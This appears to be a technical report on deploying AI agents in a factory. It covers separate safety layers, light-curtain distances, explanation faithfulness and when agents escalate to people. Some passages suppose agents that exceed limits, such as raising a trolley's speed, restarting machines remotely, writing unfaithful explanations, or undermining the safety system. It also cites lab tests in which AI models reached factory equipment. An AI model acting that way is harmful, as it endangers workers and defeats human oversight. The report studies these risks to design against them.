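S is the distance from the light curtain to the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection to standstill. D_DS is extra distance added because a person can reach past the device, and Z allows for things like measurement error and fading brakes. For someone walking, K is 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the light curtain has to be 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres from the danger, plus D_DS and Z.

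If the robot had to wait 20 seconds for a supervisor to approve the stop, a person could walk 32 metres in that time, so the light curtain would have to be more than 32 metres away. A language-model agent that needs 30 seconds to answer would add 48 metres to the required distance, while a PLC that reacts in 10 milliseconds adds 16 millimetres. Human approval therefore can't serve as the protective function here, even if the supervisor always makes the right decision. Supervisors can still approve less urgent decisions, such as whether to change the robot's program.

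The speed of 1.6 metres per second is a convention for ordinary walking. The previous edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery -- Positioning of safeguards with respect to the approach speeds* (2010) explicitly excluded running, jumping and falling.

The required distance also depends on conditions that an agent may be able to change. When the machine itself moves, the formula adds the distance it travels before it stops. Suppose a driverless trolley moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops in 0.6 seconds after travelling 0.35 metres, while a person coming towards it covers 0.96 metres. Its scanner has to detect people at least 1.31 metres away, plus supplements. If the scheduling agent raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second to catch up with late orders, the 1.31 metres grows to 2.07. A scanner set for the lower speed could then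 detect a person too late, even though it was working correctly. The safety system has to enforce the speed limit itself or enlarge the scanner's zone as the trolley speeds up.

### The argument for a separate layer

In the usual design, an AI agent may run production while a separate safety system prevents injuries. The argument that this makes the AI acceptable has four premises:

1. The AI can cause serious harm only through machine actions that the safety system can detect and block.
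2. The safety system can bring the machine to a safe state in time and hold it there.
3. Engineers have verified the safety system to the level that the risk requires.
4. Neither a fault in the AI nor anything it does can disable the safety system.

If all four are true, people are protected from any error the AI makes, except in the rare case that the safety system fails. Engineers have to verify only some sensors, relays and a short program, which is far easier than proving a language model safe. That verification also stays valid even if the plant replaces the model every month, whereas a record of clean heating cycles does not.

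International guidance already contains a version of this argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its position relative to the safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the identical Indian edition. The examples in the table are from the invented plant.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
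|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A program that looks for faults in a light curtain |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A coding assistant for the safety controller's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An energy agent whose settings make a furnace cut-off act more often |
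| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | An assistant that writes shift reports |

The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient methods were known at publication. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III. At Level D, existing safety methods are enough for all three classes, which amounts to accepting the separate-layer argument. At every other level, there was no known way to reduce risk sufficiently when using Class III technology.

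Level D covers fewer agents than one might expect, because an agent can make a furnace more dangerous without making its safety system less reliable. Suppose a furnace has an over-temperature cut-off that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Under ordinary control, the furnace reaches its temperature limit once in ten years, so it overheats dangerously about once in 10,000 years. If the energy agent's settings bring it to the limit once a year, dangerous overheating becomes ten times as frequent, about once in 1,000 years, even though the cut-off is as reliable as before.

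Engineers can largely restore the argument by designing the cut-off as if the agent might trigger it at any moment. Accidents then can't happen more often than the cut-off fails, however badly the agent behaves. Engineers would still need to cap the number of trips, because relays wear out with use.

### Harm outside the safety system's reach

The premise about machine actions is the weakest of the four, because each safety function protects against one specific event and an agent can do harm in other ways. The energy agent's fan speeds could leave soft spots in a batch of gears without the furnace exceeding its temperature limit, so the cut-off would not act. The gears may then break years after leaving the plant. In a food factory, an agent might shorten a rinse to save water and leave cleaning chemicals in the next batch, even though every guard on the mixer works properly. An agent can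 also run a fan at a speed that gradually cracks its blades while the vibration stays below the trip limit.

Even close to the machine, each protective measure covers only some hazards. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) does not cover ejected material, heat, fumes, gases, falling loads or the failure of mechanical parts. Someone standing behind the light curtain could still be hit by a shaft that slips from the robot's gripper. A solid fence can stop the shaft, but someone must first anticipate that hazard.

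The plant can guard against these harms in other ways, such as a hardness test that every batch must pass and no agent can skip. These safeguards are usually weaker than a light curtain. If 2 per cent of the gears in a large batch are soft and an inspector tests five, the chance of finding a soft one is about 10 per cent.

Most of these harms develop slowly, however, so a person has time to prevent them. A new hardening schedule or a shorter rinse can wait a day for the process engineer's approval. Human approval is too slow to stop a robot arm, but it is well suited to preventing many of the harms that the safety system misses.

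### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine isn't always safe. Plants often harden steel by lowering it red-hot into a tank of oil. If the lift stops halfway, the hot steel at the surface can set the oil on fire, so once the load has touched the oil, it is usually safer to finish lowering it. Switching off a furnace that contains flammable gas can also be dangerous, because air may leak in as the furnace cools and form an explosive mixture. Such a furnace needs a controlled purge with an inert gas that works even during a power cut.

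The separate layer can still work in these cases, but it has to detect which stage the process has reached and carry out the right sequence, which gives engineers more to verify. Engineers could let an AI agent choose the safest response, since it has more information about the process, but the agent would then be part of the safety function, and the argument for leaving it unproved would no longer apply.

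The plant also needs a safe fallback for the AI itself. If it disconnects the energy agent during a heating cycle, the fans need a speed to return to. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, advises operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds at which control goes back to systems without AI, and to add the new ways AI can fail to their existing safety procedures.

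Protective equipment can create hazards. In July 1984, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience against a safety pole. Rescuers had to free him before taking him to hospital. Stopping a robot in that position would leave the person trapped, so a robot cell also needs a way to release them.

A more recent accident shows that a standstill isn't always a safe state. Washington State's programme for investigating workplace deaths examined the death of a 45-year-old man at a bottled-water plant in December 2015. According to Claims Journal's (2019) account of the findings, a strip of plastic was interfering with the sensors of a driverless forklift, and the man reached under the raised forks to remove it without first cutting the power. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted and lowered its forks, crushing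 him against the vehicle. A sticker on the machine warned workers to stay clear of the forks.

The forklift may have been doing what its program required, since a machine whose sensors detect no obstruction has no obvious reason to wait. The danger was that removing the obstruction also removed the reason for the stop. A proper safe state would have lasted until someone cut the power or reset the machine from outside the danger zone. IFA's account of the design process covers foreseeable misuse and fault clearing for this reason. It allows warnings in place of technical protection only in exceptional cases.

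An AI agent could cause the same accident by clearing a fault remotely while a technician was still under the forks. The plant should therefore let its maintenance agent report a stopped trolley but never restart one.

One accident can't show how common such deaths are, and official records are little help. Claims Journal notes that injury data lack details of how robot accidents happened. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace safety regulator, returns a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also an employee who died of natural causes. Nobody can use such a list to compare robots directed by AI agents with those that follow a fixed program.

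### AI inside the safety function

Manufacturers have good reasons to want AI in the safety system itself. A light curtain stops the machine for a trolley or a dropped box just as it does for a person, while a camera with an AI model could tell them apart and avoid many needless stops.

The required reliability is far higher than ordinary accuracy figures. If a camera system replaces the light curtain, people enter the cell once an hour, and the model misses one person in 1,000, it will fail to protect someone about once in 1,000 hours. The limit at PL d is less than once in a million hours. To meet it, the system would have to miss fewer than one person in a million, and by the rule of three, demonstrating this would take a test of 3 million entries without a miss. Not every miss would injure someone. The camera also gets many frames of each person, but a dark coat or glare from a window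 can spoil them all at once, so the extra frames help less than their number suggests.

A model that keeps learning is even harder to approve. In TR 5469's example classification, AI at Levels A to C may learn only during development, because each change during operation moves the system further from the behavior that engineers tested. Only Level D allows learning during operation, so a self-improving agent would have to stay completely separate from the safety function.

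An AI camera can still be a useful addition. It could slow the robot when someone approaches, while the light curtain still stops the robot if the person keeps walking. If the camera fails, people have the same protection as before, as long as they haven't started relying on the robot to slow down.

Formal rules for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Nemko, a certification company, points out that the report is informative, not mandatory. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to add requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions.

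ISO/IEC began work on the first part of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* in May 2024, according to the project page. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is complete, a manufacturer that wants to use AI to stop a robot has to produce much of the safety case itself, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the relevant safety standards.

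### Shared parts and intruders

A safety system that is separate on paper can still fail from the same cause as the AI. If the over-temperature cut-off and the energy agent read the same probe, a fault in it can give both a wrong temperature, so the cut-off needs its own probe. The two systems may also share a power supply, a network or a configuration file. Development tools can introduce shared faults too. If one language model drafts both the safety program and its tests, the same error may appear in both and go undetected.

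The safety system must withstand deliberate intrusion as well as accidental faults. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes 2026 laboratory tests in which AI models reached factory equipment and operator displays. The calculation for the two relay channels doesn't cover intrusion, because an intruder who can change one channel will probably try to change the other.

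ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new first part of ISO 10218, treats a robot as an incomplete machine because its danger also depends on its tools, its load and the cell around it. ANSI's list of the main changes includes clearer functional safety requirements, two classes of robot with different safety requirements, and cybersecurity to the extent that it affects robot safety. The Robot Report explains that the second part covers integrating robots into applications and cells. A plant can therefore buy a robot that meets the first part and still have an unsafe cell, for example if an agent can raise the robot's speed after engineers have set the distance to the light curtain.

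The example plant could keep its safety program on a separate controller and require a physical key to change it. The plant's maintenance agent would still benefit from the safety system's data, since frequent stops may be an early sign of a fault. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving outside systems standing access to that network. A one-way link would let the agent count every stop but not send anything back over the link to the controller that stops the robot.

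## Explanations for the people who must act on them

A light curtain can stop a robot without anyone having to understand why. But much of what the example plant's agents produce is advice, and someone has to decide whether to follow it. An explanation tells a named person why a system gave an output, in a form that suits the decision that person has to make. One output may therefore need several explanations.

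For example, Fan 3 in one of the plant's furnaces usually vibrates at 1.6 mm/s, but over three weeks the vibration rises to 3.1 mm/s. The limit for a fan with a 30-kilowatt motor and a rigid base is 2.8 mm/s, so Fan 3 should run only until it can be repaired. The maintenance agent raises an alarm, puts the probability of a worn bearing at 75 per cent and requests an inspection.

| Person | Decision about fan 3 | What the explanation must contain | How soon |
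|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finish the batch, slow the fan or stop it | Which fan, how urgent, what to do now | Seconds |
| Maintenance technician | Which part to check and what to bring | Suspected part, supporting readings, past repairs, a test that would confirm the fault | Minutes to hours |
| Process engineer | Whether the batch is sound and the fan limits still suit | Changes in fan speed and gas temperature, likely effect on hardness | Before the batch ships |
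| Safety assessor | Whether the agent keeps its approval | Inputs and versions used, tested range, known errors, any effect on safety functions | Days to weeks |
| Accident investigator | What caused the accident | Complete record of readings, outputs, approvals and actions, in order | Weeks later, from records made at the time |

The operator's explanation has to be the shortest. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback from three experts on machine-written explanations of why an optimiser had changed the pressure and speed of a mill that crushes ore between two rolls. The experts skipped the breakdown of causes and looked for the recommendation, and they preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Informal comments from three people are weak evidence, but putting the recommendation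 first takes a plant almost no effort.

Explanations also need to suit the pace of the work. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* proposes different visual explanations for periodic checks of trays and for continuous monitoring of a conveyor. An inspector checking a tray has time to study a display that would be useless for monitoring a moving conveyor.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

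People often mistake transparency, traceability and confidence for explanation. Transparency is access to how a system is built. Even if the supplier published all the agent's code, the technician wouldn't know what was wrong with fan 3. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct where an output came from, including the sensor, the time of the reading and the model version. The investigator can't work without it, but a complete trace may run to thousands of lines without giving a reason. Confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the 75 per cent is well calibrated, about 75 of every 100 alarms with that figure are real, but the technician can't tell from the number which part to bring.

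An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful, that is, without identifying what drove the output. Suppose the agent has learned from old work orders that technicians replace bearings after 8,000 hours, and fan 3's bearing has run for 7,900. The bearing's age may account for most of the 75 per cent, while a language model writes a fluent explanation that attributes it to vibration.

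An engineer can test the paragraph by giving the agent the same data with the vibration set back to 1.6 mm/s. If the probability stays near 75 per cent, the paragraph is unfaithful. A faithful version would be less impressive but more useful, because it would show that the alarm reflects little more than the replacement schedule. The reasoning a language model writes out, such as the chiller agent's Thought steps, needs the same kind of test. Readers can't be relied on to notice an unfaithful explanation, because people tend to believe plausible long explanations without examining their accuracy or logic, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

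In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ran such a test on programs that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Each program came with a heatmap, which colours the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most. They blanked out the regions in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how fast the program's confidence in its answer fell. On their scale, where a lower score means a more faithful heatmap, one pairing of program and heatmap method scored 0.21 and three others scored between 0.43 and 0.53.

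Blurring the regions instead of blanking them reversed the order of the programs. A faithfulness score therefore applies only to a particular combination of program, heatmap method and test, and a supplier who quotes one should name all three. Similarly, setting fan 3's vibration reading to zero would imitate a stopped fan, and the agent might react to that, so the fan's usual reading is a better substitute.

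### Attribution: which inputs mattered

Attribution divides an output among the inputs. A common method, SHAP, borrows from game theory a rule for sharing winnings among players who cooperated. Suppose the agent uses only vibration and bearing temperature, and gives these probabilities of a worn bearing:

| | Usual temperature | Today's temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Usual vibration | 5% | 15% |
| Today's vibration | 35% | 75% |

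Vibration adds 30 points if it changes first (from 5 to 35) and 60 if it changes second (from 15 to 75), so its share is the average, 45 points. Temperature adds 10 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full rise of 70 points. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could change.

For a neural network that reads the raw vibration signal, Grad-CAM can mark the time intervals or frequencies that most influenced the result. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary, but notes that their faster versions still need to be tested for accuracy and for their effect on operators' confidence.

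Factory data cause several problems for attribution. The shares describe the model, not the machine, so a loose sensor that reads 3.1 mm/s gets the same 45 points as a worn bearing. They also depend on the baseline. If the engineer compares fan 3 with the average of a mixed group of fans that usually run at 3.0 mm/s, its vibration gets almost no share, although it has nearly doubled. And if two sensors measure the same bearing, they may divide the share, so both look unimportant.

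Settings at the limit of their permitted range need separate treatment. Darm and colleagues found a way to calculate the shares for their ore mill in about 8 seconds instead of 6 minutes, but it works only when the best setting lies inside that range. When electricity is expensive, the plant's energy agent may hold fan 3 at 80 per cent of rated speed because it isn't allowed to go lower. The explanation should then give the limit as the main reason for that speed.

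### Counterfactuals: what would change the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. For fan 3, the explanation might be that the agent would not have raised an alarm if the vibration had been below 2.5 mm/s. A program finds these explanations by searching for the smallest input change that alters the output. The operator learns how close the agent was to raising no alarm, which a list of shares doesn't show.

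The smallest change in the data that would clear an alarm can be bad for the machine. Slowing fan 3 to 80 per cent of its rated speed might bring the vibration under 2.5 mm/s and clear the alarm while the bearing kept wearing out. An engineer therefore has to restrict the search for such changes to those that would repair the fault or rule it out, such as replacing the bearing or taking a reading from a second sensor.

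Counterfactuals can also persuade people to agree with the AI, which is useful only when the AI is right. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three styles of explanation for predictions about business processes. Among participants in the low-accuracy group, counterfactuals raised average agreement with the AI from 3.16 to 3.48, the highest of the three styles.

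### Physical mechanisms

Maintenance technicians learn to reason about physical causes, and an account in those terms gives them something to check. If the fixed outer ring of a ball bearing has a pit, each ball strikes the pit as it rolls past. For a simple bearing, the number of strikes per second is

f = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d / D)

where n is the number of balls, r is the shaft's turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball and D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. With nine balls, 25 turns a second and a ratio d / D of 0.2, f is 90. A peak at 90 hertz in the vibration signal therefore points to the outer ring, whereas an unbalanced fan would vibrate mainly at 25 hertz.

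The technician can test this by slowing the fan to 20 turns a second. A peak from the bearing should move to 72 hertz, while interference from the mains supply would stay at the same frequency.

The method depends on correct records and detailed readings. If someone fitted an eight-ball bearing of otherwise similar proportions and didn't record it, the peak would be at 80 hertz, and an agent checking 90 hertz would miss it. A single overall vibration value per hour can't reveal the peak either, because it contains no frequency information. A language model can also describe the mechanism without having checked for the peak, so the explanation should give the measured frequency beside the expected one.

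### Evidence trails and Condition Insight

An evidence trail links each claim to its source. For fan 3, it would link the rise in vibration to the readings, the 2.8 limit to the standard, and an earlier failure of the same bearing type to its work order. The technician can open each source and disagree with it.

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system called Condition Insight that works this way. Ordinary software first compiles an asset's work orders, alerts, health scores and summaries of its meter readings, along with the known ways each component can fail. Using only this information, a language model writes findings and recommendations and classifies the asset as Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data. A separate program then works out the category from fixed rules and compares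 its result with the model's. The system gives advice and takes no action by itself.

The summaries determine what the model can detect. One of them, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations a reading lies from the average. If fan 3's vibration climbs steadily from 1.6 to 3.1 mm/s, the average over that period is 2.35 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the latest reading has a z-score of only 1.7. A steady rise of any size gives about the same z-score, so it would never reach a common alarm threshold of 3. Condition Insight also summarises trends and drift, and an explanation of the fan 3 alarm would have to rely on those.

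IBM's team evaluated the system on about 1,500 assets of 16 classes at 14 sites. When the researchers only asked for a summary, the model's category matched the fixed rules for about 70 per cent of assets. When they wrote the rules into the instructions, it matched for about 90 per cent, and the average number of findings fell from 4.9 to about 3.2. A second language model, acting as judge, rated fewer than 1 per cent of statements as unsupported in every configuration, although the paper gives both 0.2 and 0.8 per cent for the full system.

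The judge graded each statement from 1 to 3, and only a 1 counted as unsupported, so a statement that was partly grounded but went beyond the data got a 2 and passed. Agreement with the rules shows that the model followed its instructions, not that the machine was in the stated condition. O'Donncha and colleagues didn't compare the findings with later failures or test whether they helped technicians make better decisions. Based on discussions with practitioners, they estimate that the system cuts the time needed to compile the evidence for each asset from 20 or 30 minutes to under 30 seconds. That may be its most practical benefit, since a technician is more likely to check the evidence for fan 3 if it takes half a minute to open.

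### Mixed machines, joint events and unfamiliar failures

On a floor with mixed machines, each explanation has to be specific to the machine it concerns. For fan 3, it has to include the 2.8 limit and the fan's power and base, which determine that limit. For the plant's oldest mill, it has to make clear that there is no vibration reading. Otherwise, a language model may fill the gap with what is typical of newer mills.

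When several agents are involved, faithful explanations from each may still fail to explain what happened. Suppose the energy agent slows fan 3 at 13:50, which masks the worn bearing. The vibration falls to 2.4 mm/s at 13:51, the maintenance agent withdraws its inspection request at 13:55, and at 14:30 the scheduling agent books the furnace for an urgent night batch because no inspection is pending. The bearing seizes at 02:00. Each agent can give a true reason for its own action, but none of those reasons explains why the plant loaded an urgent batch into a furnace with a worn fan.

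The investigator needs to know how the agent and the machine acted together, which requires a single log covering both. For every action, the log should record what the agent had read, what it requested, what the machine then did, which version of the agent was running, and which fan and batch were involved.

The agents' clocks also have to agree. If the energy agent's clock is two minutes fast, the slowdown is logged at 13:52, after the vibration had fallen, and the investigator may rule out the true cause. Accuracy to within a few seconds would be enough for these agents, but reconstructing the actions of PLCs may require millisecond accuracy.

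Rare failures call for a different statement, that the case lies outside the agent's training data. Suppose a blade breaks off fan 3 and the vibration jumps from 1.6 to 3.1 mm/s in one second. An agent trained on worn bearings may still report a worn bearing, and SHAP will still divide the probability into shares, because the arithmetic works for any input. The explanation should also report that the plant's records contain four seized bearings and no broken blade, and that vibration has never risen this fast in the training data. Condition Insight's Not Enough Data label covers only part of this problem, because a broken blade can produce plenty of data that is all unlike the training data.

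### What experiments with people have found

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a factory, an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each one. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score and a heatmap of the suspected defect. They analysed the results of 48 workers. They then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

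| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and faulty items. The workers gained 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0, and the heatmaps didn't slow them down. This is strong evidence for that task. The evidence in the last row is weaker because, judging by its scores, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so each figure for wrong advice is based on five images.

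The radiologists overruled less of the wrong advice when it came with heatmaps. Their results probably differed from the circuit-board inspectors' because of how easily each group could check the explanation. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see that a component is missing, but a faint shadow on a lung is hard to judge even when highlighted. The bearing in fan 3 is inside a housing, so the technician's situation is closer to the radiologists' than to the inspectors'.

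No direct replication with factory workers seems to have appeared, and later studies of written explanations are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing the AI's prediction improved participants' accuracy, but the explanation that followed raised only their confidence.

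*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI more often when given explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

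User satisfaction isn't proof of better decisions either. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven scenarios, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised participants' sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gain in perceived understanding was largest in the product-defect scenario. The study didn't measure whether participants actually understood more or trusted the right outputs, and a plant that surveyed its technicians in the same way wouldn't find out either.

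*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a better measure. In its user study of product images, an explanation that the user finds helpful counts as effective if the user judges the prediction correctly, and as misleading if the user judges it wrongly. The plant could apply this measure by giving technicians old alarms, some real and some false, with and without explanations, and scoring the real and false alarms separately.

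Reporting the quality of an explanation may also help. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gave users a score for how well each explanation matched the picture it described and how well it supported the AI's answer over the alternatives. On one set of questions about pictures, the best version raised users' accuracy by 11.1 per cent and cut over-reliance by 15.4 per cent. For fan 3, the score could be the result of the test that resets the vibration to 1.6 mm/s.

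### When tested reliability is enough

Some engineers would rather have an accurate system than an explainable one. Soldatos (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, disagrees, arguing that AI for human-centred factories can't rely on black-box models. But the experiments partly support the engineers. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research in which recommendations without reasons improved decisions, while adding a narrative explanation increased compliance without improving the outcome. In the Siemens experiment, the AI alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent, higher than that of workers who saw only its score and nearly as high as that of workers who also had heatmaps.

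The objection holds for decisions that recur often under stable conditions and whose results the plant can soon measure, such as sorting circuit boards, or adjusting a fan within approved limits if someone checks the hardness of the gears. It also holds for any action too fast for a person to consider. In these cases, spending on testing will probably do more good than spending on explaining each output, although the plant still needs a log.

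Explanations also can't make up for an unreliable detector. If a technician received 250 alarms a day, nearly all of them false, reading a two-minute explanation of each would take more than eight hours.

The objection fails where the plant can't do the testing or where the output doesn't settle what to do. Four seized bearings are too few to establish how reliable the agent is on fan 3, so the technician has to judge this alarm on its own evidence. Even if the alarm were perfectly reliable, the technician would still have to work out whether to bring a bearing, a balancing weight or a new sensor.

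## When an agent should stop or ask a person

A good explanation is no help if the agent never puts the decision to a person. In an escalation, the agent keeps the decision until some condition arises, such as a reading outside its tested range, and then hands it to a person or to a higher automatic layer. Factories have other ways to involve people or stop machines, which are easy to confuse with escalation:

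- an alarm tells an operator that something abnormal needs a prompt response, whether or not an agent had a decision to make about it;
- an approval gate makes the agent wait for a person every time, as when only a maintenance planner can take a machine out of service;
- an emergency stop lets anyone nearby halt a machine by pressing a button, without weighing a proposal first.

The difference between an alarm and an escalation matters most when both appear on the same screen. Acknowledging an alarm only confirms that the operator has seen it, while an escalation requires a decision. If the software treated the two responses alike, a tired operator could approve a new fan speed while trying to silence an alarm.

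### Responses in order of available time

The right response depends first on how long the plant has before harm occurs. The times below are rough figures for the example plant.

| Time available | Response | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Automatic protection | The light curtain stops the robot |
| Seconds | Fallback to a simpler controller | The PLC ignores the energy agent and returns the fans to full speed |
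| Seconds to minutes | Reduced operation | A trolley with a weak battery drops to half speed |
| Minutes | Notice to a person | The operator learns that fan 3 is vibrating more, and can step in while the agent carries on within its limits |
| Ten minutes to days | Request for approval | The process engineer decides on a new hardening schedule before the next batch |

Automatic protection and fallback have to work without a person, because a supervisor's approval would come too late.

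One event can trigger several responses. Suppose the furnace's temperature probe reading differs by 15 degrees from an estimate based on the heaters' power use. The PLC takes back control of the fans from the energy agent, the furnace holds its present temperature, and the operator gets a notice. Holding the temperature gives the process engineer perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether to continue, because steel that stays hot for too long develops coarse grains and becomes brittle.

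In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) considers this combination of fast reactive control and slower supervisory reasoning the most practical template for agents. He says it usually fails through poor coordination, such as unclear authority between the layers or missing criteria for handing over. The plant therefore has to decide how the energy agent regains control of the fans. If it did so whenever the two temperatures agreed, a loose probe could make control switch back and forth all night. Waiting for the engineer to restore control is safer and wastes little more than some electricity.

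### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the energy agent wants to try a lower fan speed on a batch of gears. Let *p* be the chance that this is the wrong action and *L* the loss if it is. Let *c* be the cost of asking the process engineer, including the engineer's time and the cost of waiting. Let *q* be the chance that the action is still wrong after the engineer reviews it.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss is *c* + *qL*. Asking pays when

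*pL* > *c* + *qL*

*p* > *c*/*L* + *q*

If a batch is worth €50,000, a review costs €200 and *q* is 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 per cent. At a *p* of 2 per cent, acting alone would cost an average of €1,000, compared with €700 for asking.

| Loss *L* | *c*/*L* | Threshold for asking |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 40% | 41% |
| €5,000 | 4% | 5% |
| €50,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| €5,000,000 | 0.004% | 1.004% |

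When the possible loss is small, the agent should act even if it is quite unsure. As the loss grows, the threshold falls toward *q* but never below it, because a review can't help if it is as likely to be wrong as the agent. For very large losses, the plant would do better to improve the review. Halving *q* on the €5 million decision saves €25,000 on average, which would pay for a second engineer to check it.

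Treating *q* as a constant can mislead. If only 0.5 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong, a review that leaves 1 per cent wrong must be overturning some right ones. Suppose instead that the engineer catches a fraction *r* of wrong actions and never overturns a right one. Then *q* = (1 − *r*)*p*, and asking is worthwhile when *p* > *c*/(*rL*). For an engineer who catches 90 per cent, the threshold is 0.44 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. At a *p* of 1 per cent, the agent should therefore ask under this assumption, but not if *q* is constant. A plant can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by recording how often its reviewers catch bad proposals and how often they reject good ones.

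A harmless fallback may be better than either acting or asking. Running the fans at full speed might waste €30 of electricity, while asking would cost €700 at a *p* of 2 per cent. In that case, the agent should leave the fans at full speed and add its idea to a list that the engineer reads once a week.

An agent's estimates should not decide whether a robot stops for a person. The safety function decides that without them, and the plant doesn't have to put a price on an injury.

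### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a value for *p*, and for rare events nobody has a good one. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 214 similar cycles without a failure before the plant could be reasonably confident that *p* is below 1.4 per cent. With 30 clean cycles, *p* could be as high as 10 per cent, so the agent should ask. Even if *p* averages 0.5 per cent, it could be tiny for most batches and 20 per cent for the few that contain heavy shafts. The agent would then have to ask about the shafts despite its excellent overall record.

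*L* can depend on what other agents do. Suppose a 20-minute delay in heating normally costs the plant €100 in lost furnace time. A review costs €200, so the energy agent should never ask about the delay. But if the maintenance agent has already slowed the mill, the same 20 minutes will almost certainly make the shafts miss their lorry, and the customer may charge €5,000 for late delivery. The threshold drops from more than 100 per cent to 5 per cent, so the agent should ask. A fixed table of losses in the energy agent would not include this change. The program that adds up the agents' delays therefore also has to recalculate the loss before each decision.

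The deadline may also pass before anyone answers. Suppose the engineer replies in time in 60 per cent of cases, and otherwise the plant holds the batch at a cost of €2,000. Asking then costs 200 + (0.6 × 500) + (0.4 × 2,000) = €1,300 on average, and the threshold rises from 1.4 to 2.6 per cent. If the plant treated silence as consent, the agent would proceed without review in the other 40 per cent of cases. Every request should therefore include a deadline and a default action if nobody responds. The agent can often avoid the problem by asking earlier. If the heating cycle has to start at 14:40 and engineers usually take 15 minutes to reply, a request sent at 14:35 is unlikely to be answered in time.

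### Signals that can trigger an escalation

An agent could escalate when its confidence is low. For the €50,000 batch, it would ask a person whenever it was less than 98.6 per cent sure. This works only if its confidence is well calibrated, which is hard to check. If the true error rate were 3 per cent instead of 1.4, a test on 100 cases would still find at most one error about a fifth of the time. Good calibration on ordinary batches also doesn't show that the agent's confidence will be reliable when a blade breaks. If the agent is a language model, the percentage it writes in a sentence may never have been tested against its error rate.

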